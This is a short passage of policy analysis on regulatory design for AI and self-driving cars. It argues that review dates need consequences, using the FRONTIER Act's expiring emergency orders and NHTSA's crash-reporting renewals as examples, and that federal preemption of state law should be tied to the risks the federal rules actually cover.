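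A review date needs a consequence for missing it, because the FAA repeatedly missed statutory deadlines. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are a good example of such a consequence, since they would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the government acted again. Reviews also give lobbyists regular chances to seek changes, as carmakers did during the renewals of NHTSA's crash-reporting order. But NHTSA gave way mainly on deadlines and paperwork, so a regulator can review a rule without giving up its substance.

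Congress could make preemption start when the federal rules take effect, and limit it to the risks those rules cover. Americans for Prosperity's coalition wanted Congress to displace state laws first and write the framework later, which would leave the gap in regulation that opponents of the self-driving bills and the AI moratorium complained about. Limiting preemption also seems to win support. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed preemption to the catastrophic risks that the bill regulates, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases.
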